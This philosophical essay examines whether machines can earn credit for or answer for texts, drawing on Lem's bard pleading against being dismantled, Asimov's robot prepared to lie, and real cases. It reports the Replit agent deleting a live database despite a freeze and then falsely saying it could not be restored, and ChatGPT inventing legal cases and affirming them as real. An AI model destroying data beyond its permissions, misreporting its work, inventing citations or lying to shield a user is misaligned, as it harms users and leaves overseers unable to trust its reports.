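A candidate that did write the poem may still be wrong about why it chose a particular word. A language model generates an explanation of its choice the same way it generates any other text, and the reason it gives may have played no part in the choice. People make this mistake too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings, who strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. To find out whether a machine picked "summer" for the metre, an examiner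 would do better to change the metre of the rest of the poem and see whether the word changes too, rather than ask the machine.

### Trurl's electronic bard

Turing did not say how anyone would build such a poet. Stanisław Lem (1974) gives a comic answer in *Trurl's Electronic Bard*. The story is from *The Cyberiad*, a book about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors who are friends and jealous rivals. The book appeared in Polish in 1965 and in Michael Kandel's English translation in 1974.

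Trurl wants to silence Klapaucius, who has been mocking one of his earlier machines, so he sets out to build a machine that writes poetry. He reads 820 tons of books on cybernetics and 12,000 tons of verse, and realises that the hardware will be easy to build compared with the program. An ordinary poet's civilization wrote the program in the poet's head, and each civilization got its own program from the one before it, back to the beginning of time. So to program a poet, Trurl has to repeat the history of the universe, or at least a good part of it. He simulates it from the first light through the ice ages to the rise of civilizations.

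This is an extreme version of the history condition. Diana gave Ernie no past before his zygote, but Trurl gives his poet a simulation of the whole past that an ordinary poet has. This is not enough, and when he asks for a poem, the machine lectures on magnetic anomalies. He weakens its logic and strengthens its emotions, and it sobs about the cruelty of the world. After another adjustment it orders him to add six floors to its nine so that it can meditate on existence. Finally he replaces all the logic circuits with "self-regulating egocentripetal narcissistors". The machine whimpers, laughs bitterly, complains of a pain on its third floor, says how sorry everyone will be when it is dead, and asks for pen and paper.

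Klapaucius comes to the first performance hoping to see his friend humiliated, and is delighted when the machine begins with verses in made-up words. After Trurl adjusts it, Klapaucius looks for the hardest request he can think of. He has already realised that no argument about the quality of the verse could be settled, as the scene quoted in the designer Marcin Wichary's essay *Seduced, shaggy Samson snored* shows. So he demands something he can check, a tragic poem about a haircut, full of love and treachery, in six rhymed lines with every word beginning with S. The machine at once recites a poem about Samson and Delilah that meets every condition. When he next asks for a sonnet in which every word begins with G, Trurl cuts the power and protests that he did not build a great talent to solve crossword puzzles. Klapaucius then asks for a love poem in the language of tensor algebra, gets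 a rather good one, and makes an excuse to leave.

When other poets hear about the machine, the avant-garde ones visit first, and they leave in triumph because it writes only in the old styles. But it can reprogram itself, and its special circuits make it crave glory, so it soon learns to write poems nobody can understand. After that it lets each challenger recite, grasps the pattern of his verse, and answers with a poem in the same style that is a few hundred times better. The third-rate poets can't tell good poetry from bad, so they go home unharmed, but the good ones despair, and several throw themselves off a cliff. Other poets protest, beat Trurl so badly that he ends up in hospital, and shoot at the machine, but the bullets bounce off.

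One night Trurl goes to take the machine apart. It notices the pliers in his hand and pleads for mercy so eloquently that he bursts into tears and drops his tools. He runs back to his room through a hall chest-deep in manuscripts, and changes his mind about sparing the machine only when the electricity bill arrives.

### What the plea is worth

Lem does not print the plea, so readers have to judge it by its effect on Trurl. That effect mainly shows that the machine is good at moving people, which readers already knew, because the bard can write a persuasive poem on any theme to order. It could presumably have written a beautiful poem in favour of dismantling old machines too.

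A machine poet's plea for its life can be weak evidence that it has an interest in surviving. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 per cent of machine poets have this interest, and that 95 per cent of those would plead if someone came to dismantle them. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the others would plead, because their programs draw on centuries of poems in which people beg for their lives. Among 1,000 machines, 95 would then plead and have the interest, and 810 would plead without it. Hearing a plea should therefore raise the estimated probability that a machine has the interest only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

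The estimate is much higher for a machine that has never come across begging. If only 5 in 100 of the machines without the interest would plead, that makes 45 machines, and the estimate rises to about 68 per cent. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test of machine consciousness that relies on the same idea. The machine's builders would keep it away from human talk about experience while it developed, and then see whether it could grasp ideas such as life after death. The test would be useless for Trurl's bard, because Trurl set up its program from the classics, and for any chatbot that has learned from the internet.

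Frankenstein's creature was eloquent too, but readers could also judge him by what he did, and they can judge the bard the same way. Trurl eventually ships it to an asteroid with an atomic power source, where it has plenty of energy but no readers. It starts broadcasting its poems on every wavelength, stupefying the crews of passing rockets. This is fairly good evidence that it wants an audience, perhaps better evidence than its plea is that it wants to live. Its glory-seeking circuits also suggest that it wants an audience. A machine that wants fame has a reason to avoid being dismantled, whether or not it fears death.

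A machine that wants something in this sense may still have no interest that anyone must respect. A chess program avoids losing its queen, but taking the queen doesn't wrong it. Whether dismantling the bard would be bad for it probably depends on whether it experiences anything when it laughs bitterly, and its plea barely helps us settle that. But Trurl did not have to decide that night. He could switch the bard off and store it carefully, so that it could be switched on again. Charlie gave up that option when he swung the hammer. Sending the bard to an asteroid was also a reasonable compromise, though not for the rocket crews.

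### Readers and AI poems

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published two experiments on machine verse in November 2024. They chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of each. They kept the first five it produced for each poet, without selecting for quality. Then 1,634 people each read five poems by a single poet and five imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, which carries the journal's press release, adds that the five poems least often judged human were all by real poets.

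In the second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who believed a poem came from an AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 than those who believed a human had written it, whoever the real author was. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Porter and Machery thought this was because the AI poems were easier to follow. People expected to like human poetry more, so when they liked a poem they assumed a human had written it, and when they found a human poem difficult they mistook the difficulty for incoherent AI writing.

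In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) accepts that explanation but rejects the claim in the study's title that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. His simple rule for telling them apart is that a poem is ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly sorts about 88 per cent of the poems of each kind. Davis found it by looking at those same poems, which inflates that figure, but the rule also correctly classifies as human 85 per cent of the 702 poems in a standard anthology. He thinks readers would have done very well if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

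Two-thirds of the readers said they were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, since those who reported more experience with poetry did no better. Davis also recalls an older experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who in the 1920s gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. One student compared some bombast by Alfred Noyes to Keats, and another felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne.

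A more basic defect was that some of ChatGPT's imitations copied the poets' own lines. One of its Chaucer poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and a Dickinson poem began with a whole stanza of Dickinson's. A reader who attributed those lines to a human poet was right, although the experiment would count the answer as a mistake. As in Turing's "summer's day" example, a machine was credited with a human poet's words, though here it happened by accident.

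ChatGPT-3.5 was already old when these results appeared, and later findings are harder to attribute to readers' inexperience. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon compared 28 writers from graduate writing programmes with three language models. The writers and models produced short prose passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the passages in pairs without knowing their source. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human writer 82.7 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62 per cent of the time. The 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI's writing in both cases.

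So the obvious signs that Davis found seem to have come from a chatbot's default manner, and further training can remove them. But the newer experiment was limited to short pieces of prose rather than poems, and it tested imitation, in which someone else has already invented the style. Trurl's bard beat its challengers in more or less the same way, and imitation may be the contest in which a machine has the greatest advantage.

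None of these experiments could show that a machine deserves credit, however well the machine did. If a label lowers a reader's opinion of a poem's rhythm, the label has misled him, because the rhythm is the same whoever wrote it. But originality depends on where a poem came from. A reader who learns that a poet took a striking metaphor from a friend can think less of the poet without being mistaken about the metaphor.

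### Achievements nobody earned

A machine can produce something good that nobody has earned credit for. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) call this an achievement gap and treat it as the reverse of the responsibility gap.

1. Achievement is one of the things that make work meaningful.
2. How much a person has achieved depends on the value of the result, on how far her own actions produced it, on what it cost her in effort and skill, and on whether she acted voluntarily.
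3. Automation can preserve or improve the result while shrinking the person's part in it and what it costs her.
4. Therefore automation can leave people with good results that are not their achievements, and with less meaningful work.

Suppose a woman writes verses for greeting cards. Her employer buys a program that writes them, and she now reads its verses and approves the best. The cards sell better. If a customer wrote to say that one of them had been a comfort after a funeral, she would probably be glad, and a little embarrassed to accept the thanks.

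Tracing responsibility back to whoever delegated the task, as some philosophers do to close the responsibility gap, works much less well for praise. If the tennis club's program had written a brilliant comic poem, the secretary who printed it unread would have earned no credit. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that people who use language models can be fully to blame for bad results but deserve less credit for good ones. Blame and credit differ in this way because neglecting a duty takes no skill, while writing a good poem usually does.

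Some of the credit for a machine's poems belongs to others. Trurl deserves a great deal for building the bard, which required simulating the universe, but he is no judge of poetry and could not have written one of its quatrains. The poets whose work he used deserve some credit too. A teacher may be proud of a pupil's novel without the novel being the teacher's achievement, and the same seems true of engineers and the poems their machines write.

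The gap is also narrower than Lem's suicidal poets supposed. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still admire a grandmaster's win because she found the moves herself. A machine's superiority doesn't diminish what a person does without its help. Danaher and Nyholm's argument applies when the person stops doing the work, as the card writer did, and in those cases it is hard to answer.

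Whether the machine could earn the missing credit depends partly on whether credit requires effort. The philosopher Gwen Bradford holds that an achievement must be difficult, and that effort is what makes something difficult. A poem about a haircut in which every word begins with S is difficult for a person, but it may be no harder than any other poem for a program with a large dictionary. Kandel did put in effort, because he invented the English poem about Samson instead of translating Lem's. Wichary's essay shows that the original has five lines, in which every word begins with C, about an erotomaniac named Cyprian who serenades an emperor's daughter and then kisses his aunt. Much of readers' admiration for the bard therefore belongs to Kandel.

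Still, people admire what comes easily to a gifted person. If a poet writes a perfect lyric in ten minutes, nobody thinks less of it than if she had spent a year on it. They admire her talent more, though they may admire her patience less. So effort seems to earn one kind of credit, but not all credit requires it. The bard's work did use electricity, which Trurl paid for.

Risk is a weaker candidate, because taking a risk earns a poet praise for courage, not for the poem. A poet who publishes under her own name may lose her reputation, and one who writes against a dictator may lose her life, while a chatbot that writes a bad poem loses nothing. But a rich man who keeps his poems private also risks nothing, and his poems may be excellent.

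Credit is much harder to justify without intention. If the wind blew fallen letters into a perfect couplet, nobody would deserve credit for it. This part of Jefferson's complaint about the chance fall of symbols was sound. A poet must have meant the words to have some effect and chosen them because they would have it. Turing's examination is meant to find evidence of such choices, and his example doesn't require the machine to feel anything while it chooses. If a machine's reasons really guided its choice of words, and its best lines were not Shakespeare's, it would deserve admiration for its own abilities. Shoemaker's concept of attributability allows for this. The machine would not necessarily deserve gratitude, which is a response to goodwill, because it could write a consoling poem without wishing to console anyone.

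Himma would say that the machine must also be able to feel pride to deserve credit. But readers who praise Keats, who is dead and cannot enjoy it, are describing what he did. If a machine did something similar, such praise would be accurate whether or not the machine enjoyed it.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

American courts have had to decide whether a machine can be an author, though only for copyright. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a program he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, and lost in a federal district court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit in March 2025.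 The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the appeal court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasons.

The appeal court found that the rules in the Copyright Act of 1976 fit only a human author. The Act gives the copyright to the author from the start, but a machine cannot own property. The length of protection usually depends on the author's lifespan, the author's widow or children may inherit certain rights, and a transfer needs a signature. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that authors use. The court did not ask whether the picture was any good or whether the machine had been creative. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and operated the machine. The court would not consider this, since he had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own.

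So the decision still lets people hold copyright in some works they make with AI. In January 2025 the Copyright Office advised that a person can claim the parts of a work she created or arranged, but that writing prompts does not generally give her enough control to be the author of the output. This advice fits Danaher and Nyholm's second premise fairly well, since it makes authorship depend on how far the person's own actions produced the result.

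The ruling barely addresses whether a machine could deserve praise. Copyright exists mainly to encourage people to create and publish, and the bard needed no encouragement, since it worked day and night without pay. Under American law, anyone could print its poems without paying Trurl. The appeal court accepted that people might one day build machines that respond to incentives as human authors do. It gave the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek* who once recited an ode to his cat, and the judges thought he might be a worse poet than ChatGPT. They left the rights of such machines to Congress. Scientific journals also refuse to name AI programs as authors, but chiefly because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper.

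## The robot proofreader in Asimov's "Galley Slave" and whether a machine can answer for a text

Taking responsibility for a text means at least being ready to explain why it reads as it does. In Isaac Asimov's story "Galley Slave" (*Galaxy*, December 1957), a robot seems about to do this in court. The story is set in 2034. U.S. Robots has leased a robot, EZ-27 or "Easy", to a university as a proofreader, and Simon Ninheimer, a professor of sociology, is suing the company. He says Easy rewrote parts of his book while checking the galleys, the printer's trial sheets, and made him appear to have absurdly misrepresented his colleagues' work.

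Susan Calvin, the company's chief robopsychologist, is sure that Easy would have changed the book only if someone ordered it to. When Easy refuses to discuss the matter, she infers that Ninheimer ordered it to keep quiet. The law does not allow a robot to testify in its own defence, so the company's lawyer instead questions Ninheimer, with Easy in the room, about the harm he has suffered. When Easy rises to speak, Ninheimer thinks it is about to expose him and gives himself away by shouting at it for disobeying his order to be silent.

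After the trial, Calvin tells Ninheimer that he misjudged the robot, Easy. It understood that losing the case would hurt him, so it was going to say that it had changed the text on its own.

### A confession meant to protect someone

Asimov's robots obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Easy therefore no longer had to obey Ninheimer's order to keep silent once it saw that silence would harm him. None of the laws requires a robot to tell the truth. In Asimov's earlier story "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people whatever they hope to hear, because hurt feelings count as harm.

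The two stories suggest an argument about any agent that must protect or please the people it talks to.

1. Someone who answers for a text gives other people an account of it that they can rely on.
2. People can rely on an account only if it would have been different had the facts been different.
3. An agent bound to protect or please someone gives whatever account does so, regardless of the facts.
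4. Therefore, when the truth would hurt or displease that person, the agent cannot answer for the text.

Easy would have made the same confession whether it had rewritten the book on its own initiative or on Ninheimer's orders, so the confession could not have shown the court which had happened. Calvin learned something from Easy's silence, but only because she knew the laws that produced it. She used the robot's behavior as evidence, much as a doctor uses a reflex, and did not rely on its testimony.

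People also lie to protect one another, and courts still hear a mother who testifies for her son. She may decide to tell the truth, though, and a lawyer can press her until her story breaks down. A mother who would protect her son no matter what she was asked would be as useless a witness as Easy. So the strength of Easy's commitment disqualifies it, and a human could be just as committed. Under this argument, Easy can still explain why it corrected a misspelled place name, because nobody's welfare depends on the answer, so it fails as a witness mainly in disputes, where people most need one.

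### Answerable, but not reliable

Answerability in Angela Smith's sense requires only that it make sense to demand a justification from someone, and the argument's first premise requires more than that. A habitual liar is still answerable in this sense for what he does, although nobody should believe his answers.

Whether Easy is answerable in this sense depends on the question. Asking "Why did you obey Ninheimer?" is rather like asking "Why are you so short?", since Easy has to obey any order that does not conflict with the First Law. But the First Law requires Easy to judge who will be hurt, and the changes misrepresented living scholars. The question "Why did you think this wouldn't harm them?" is about a judgment that Easy made, perhaps badly, so on Smith's view Easy may be answerable for it.

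Under David Shoemaker's division of responsibility, the changes to the book are hardly attributable to the robot, because they carried out Ninheimer's plan and expressed his spite. The lie Easy was about to tell is easier to attribute to the robot. It came from Easy's concern for the welfare of people, which Easy puts first, so one might admire the robot for the lie without believing it.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility: How We Can and Cannot Hold Machines Responsible* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard draws on Shoemaker and asks which of the ways people hold one another responsible could extend to machines. People might correct or sanction a machine so that it behaves better, and they already fine corporations, which probably can't respond as a guilty person would. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely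 to work on a system more intelligent than people.

Marc Champagne objected that people want to know whether an agent really is responsible before they blame it. Tigard replied in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021) that responsibility lies primarily in the practices of the human community, even if that community now contains machines. He agreed that AI systems are too unlike people to bear the same kinds of responsibility.

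Tigard's proposal makes sense for a thin form of accountability, since U.S. Robots could correct Easy until it stopped altering proofs. It helps much less with answerability, because correction changes what a machine says about itself as easily as what it does. If the company penalised Easy every time it denied a fault, Easy would soon admit to every fault, including those it hadn't committed.

### The Replit agent's apology

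In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit confessed to a real mistake. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent, which writes and runs software on request. According to Fortune (2025), it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, despite Lemkin's freeze on changes. When he questioned it, the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had run unauthorised commands, panicked in response to empty queries, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

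Lemkin's question had supplied much of this answer. Tom's Hardware reported that he asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze, so the agent could have confessed to most of the charge just by agreeing with him. Earlier, he had it write an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that users should not force a model to admit its mistakes. One reason to agree is that a model's later replies depend on everything in the conversation so far, including any grovelling apologies.

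Even so, the confession had some value, since Lemkin could check that the data was gone and that he had ordered a freeze. But the agent also told him that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it. The agent can't have said this to please him, since the truth was much better news. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made it up or not known what recovery options it had.

The Replit agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. Easy knew why it had changed the book and was ready to lie about it. It is doubtful that the Replit agent had any way of knowing why it ran the command. Like the plea of Trurl's bard, its talk of panic may only repeat what people write in such situations.

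Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, ultimately answered for the agent. He called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. His company also began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Masad may not have known why the agent ran the command either, but he could explain why it had been able to, and he could change that. The agent controlled neither its access to the database nor its later training, so it could not have kept any promise about them.

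OpenAI has tried to make machine confessions more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes a December 2025 report on the method. After finishing a task, the model explains how it did the work and usually admits any bad behaviour. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not reduce the model's reward for the task. This removes the kind of pressure that would have made Easy lie. But it is easier to check a confession against what a model did than against why it did it, so the training is more likely to improve reports of unauthorised commands than reports of panic.

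### Testing whether models can report their own states

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan argue that a model's statement about itself counts as introspection only if the state it describes helped cause the statement. They deny that a model introspects when it describes how it composed a piece of creative writing. They accept as introspection a case in which a model reasons about text it has just produced to work out its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is.

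Critics think this standard is too easy to meet, because another program that read the same text might reach the same conclusion. They require privileged access, meaning the model can learn something about itself that an observer with the same evidence cannot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds mixed evidence for such access. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports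 alone often cannot establish introspection, and that researchers also need to examine the mechanism that produces them.

One way to do this is to tamper with the model's internal state and see whether its report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a control text to get a pattern that represented capitals. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

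The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey added it at the right depth in the network and with the right strength. They reported it before they had written anything that could have let them guess it. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, that the setting is artificial, and that they may have invented other details, such as how intense the thought felt.

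Another of his experiments bears on who owns a text. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to consult its earlier internal states before claiming a word, which someone reading only the transcript could not do. Yet a researcher had chosen the word it claimed. With this technique, Ninheimer might have made Easy confess sincerely, and would not have needed it to lie for him.

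Later work supports the causal link but also shows a problem with asking models about themselves. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where it locates that change. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' ratings of their own emotion-like states. The question itself disturbed the state, and the rating mostly reflected the state after the question, not the earlier one researchers want to measure. Emotion ratings alone can't establish whether the same is true of reasons, but if it is, a user who asks an agent why it deleted a database may be changing what he wants to find out.

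A fluent explanation is not strong evidence of good judgment either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent of the matches right, where guessing would average 33, and reported an average confidence of 88 per cent. After Lee revealed the ages, the model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, which sounds perceptive. The study used only three texts, and the models could not carry a lesson from one session to the next, so the results do not show that this diagnosis was wrong. But the diagnosis gave readers no reason to trust the model's next answer.

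Few writers could answer for a text if that required an accurate report of what caused it, because people are also bad at explaining their own behaviour. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models to patients with certain brain injuries, who explain their own behaviour falsely and believe what they say. Healthy people do something similar. Shoppers who chose between identical stockings, for example, said they had chosen on quality.

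Answering for a text usually requires justifying what it says. A historian may have no idea why she wrote "collapse" instead of "decline", but she can show that the tax records support the stronger word. Smith's account asks for this kind of justification, and a machine might give a good one without any introspection. The weakness of machine self-reports matters much more when somebody asks why an agent deleted a database than whether a paragraph is true.

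### Why journals want a human author

Scholarly publishers need authors who can justify what they have written and will act if something is wrong with it. At the end of 2022 the journal *Nurse Education in Practice* published an editorial that named ChatGPT as an author, and later removed the name. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has held since 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. It adds that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

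The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a more detailed rule. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically review it, and approved the final version. She must also agree to be accountable for all of it, including by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for whatever it wrote.

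A chatbot can print a sentence agreeing to all this. But suppose a reader notices, two years after publication, that two images in a paper are identical. Somebody has to open the laboratory's records, find out which image is wrong, and ask the journal for a correction. The chatbot can't open the records unless a person gives it access, and the company that ran it may have withdrawn that version.

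One objection is that journals publish dead authors, who cannot do any of this. Joseph Liouville published the mathematician Évariste Galois's main papers in 1846, 14 years after Galois died. Anonymous authors seem to be a problem too. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published his t-test in 1908 under the name "Student".

Gosset is the easier case, because his editor knew who he was and could forward a question. Galois was dead by 1846 and could not reply to anyone, but he had stood behind his work while he could. The night before the duel, he asked a friend to seek the public opinion of Gauss or Jacobi on the importance of his theorems, not their truth. Liouville later checked the proofs and vouched for them. So a dead author may have taken responsibility while alive, and a living person takes over answering for the text. A writer whose identity even the editor doesn't know would fail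 the ICMJE's test as surely as a chatbot does. If he wrote an unsigned pamphlet, people would still call him its author, but they would only mean that he composed it. A machine could be an author in that sense.

The objection weakens the simplest version of the rule, that everyone named on a paper must be able to answer for it. If Liouville could vouch for Galois, a living scientist could presumably vouch for a chatbot. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed that medical journals replace authors with contributors, who say what each of them did, and guarantors, who answer for the whole paper. A program could honestly be listed as a contributor, and the disclosures that journals now require come close to this. The case for not listing it as an author is that readers expect authors to be people they can hold responsible for the text.

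Keeping a machine off the byline also makes it harder to do what Ninheimer did. He blamed a robot for changes he had ordered, in order to disgrace its makers. He feared that robots would take over scholarship and leave the scholar only to choose which orders to give. The journals' rule partly addresses that fear, since a scholar who only gives orders must still be able to defend every sentence that comes back. To do that, she has to read the sources and check the reasoning, which is a good part of the work he was afraid of losing. Lawyers skipped this work when they filed briefs citing cases a chatbot had invented.

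## Legal argument written by AI in real courts

The best-known of these briefs, filed in March 2023 in Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and the invented decisions seemed to support them.

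### Mata v. Avianca

Judge Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how invented cases ended up in a legal brief. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had limited access to federal cases and assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after checking its flow and grammar but without reading any of the cases.

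Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, but Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies, LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim about a man's death and turns into a different man's complaint that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight, and another cites itself as a precedent.

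At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases. In May he offered this exchange to the court as evidence that the program had misled him. In June he said the same exchange had confirmed his suspicion that the program had no regard for the truth. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

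Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he said the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases.

Schwartz's main excuse was that he had not known ChatGPT could invent a case, but he had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. The law treats someone as knowing a fact if he suspects it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. By this standard, Schwartz was more culpable than the tennis club's secretary who printed the comic poem unread, because she had been given no warning about the couplet. LoDuca's fault was closer to hers at first. Castel said that an inadequate check might have been merely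 unreasonable, but LoDuca had signed without checking at all.

### Dewald's avatar

*A man who used an AI avatar in court* (Neumeister, 2025) describes a hearing at a New York appeals court on 26 March 2025. Jerome Dewald, who was in a dispute with a former employer and had no lawyer, had permission to play a recorded video of his argument. The video showed an AI avatar, a smiling young man in a sweater, which introduced itself to the five judges as "a humble pro se", meaning a person who represents himself. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was counsel for the case. Dewald replied that he had generated it and that it was not a real person. She had the video switched off and told him that she did not appreciate being misled.

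Dewald had hoped the avatar would speak without his mumbling and stumbling. He had first tried to make a replica of himself but could not finish it in time. He then argued the appeal in person, stammering and reading from his phone, according to the Deccan Herald's *Man employs AI avatar in legal appeal, and judge isn't amused*.

Although he stammered, he was in one respect more useful to the judges than the fluent avatar, because they could interrupt him with a question and a recorded video could not have answered. We also can't learn much from the video about how well AI reasons about law, since an avatar can read a speech that a person wrote.

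In Asimov's story, the law barred Easy from testifying because it was a robot, but Manzanet-Daniels complained that Dewald had not told her what she was about to see. She could have made the same complaint if he had hired an actor. That same month, Arizona's Supreme Court began using two avatars, Daniel and Victoria, to summarise its rulings for the public, so anyone who doubts a summary knows which court to ask.

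New York's judges do not seem to have published a ruling on the avatar. In December 2025 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused Dewald permission to appeal further, apparently in the same dispute. Its one-sentence decision, *Jerome W. Dewald v Massachusetts Mut. Ins. Co* (2025), does not mention the avatar.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

People often say that Air Canada argued its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused it.

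Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. He wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but this was his paraphrase. By his account, the airline had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and had not explained why. That argument is odder than the version most people heard, because it would also have let the airline deny liability for what its telephone staff said.

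Rivers called this a remarkable submission. He said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. The airline had to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, and it had not. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Rivers awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

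Moffatt and Schwartz both believed a false statement from a chatbot, but Moffatt was compensated and Schwartz was fined. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another, whereas checking was part of Schwartz's job as a lawyer. Another difference is that Air Canada had set up its chatbot to answer customers' questions about its own fares, while nobody had vouched to the court for *Varghese* until LoDuca signed the brief.

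### Charlotin's database and what courts require

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court cases like Mata's, called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which generative AI produced false content, typically fake citations, and excludes fake citations with other causes. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill AI. It had 1,174 in late March, when the Los Angeles Times mentioned it in *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026), so it grew by about five cases a day. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted 17 American decisions from 31 March alone.

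The true number is certainly higher. Opponents and judges miss some fake citations, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most state trial court decisions never reach the databases that Charlotin can search. Even a complete list would not show how often AI legal argument fails, because nobody knows how many sound briefs chatbots helped to write over the same period.

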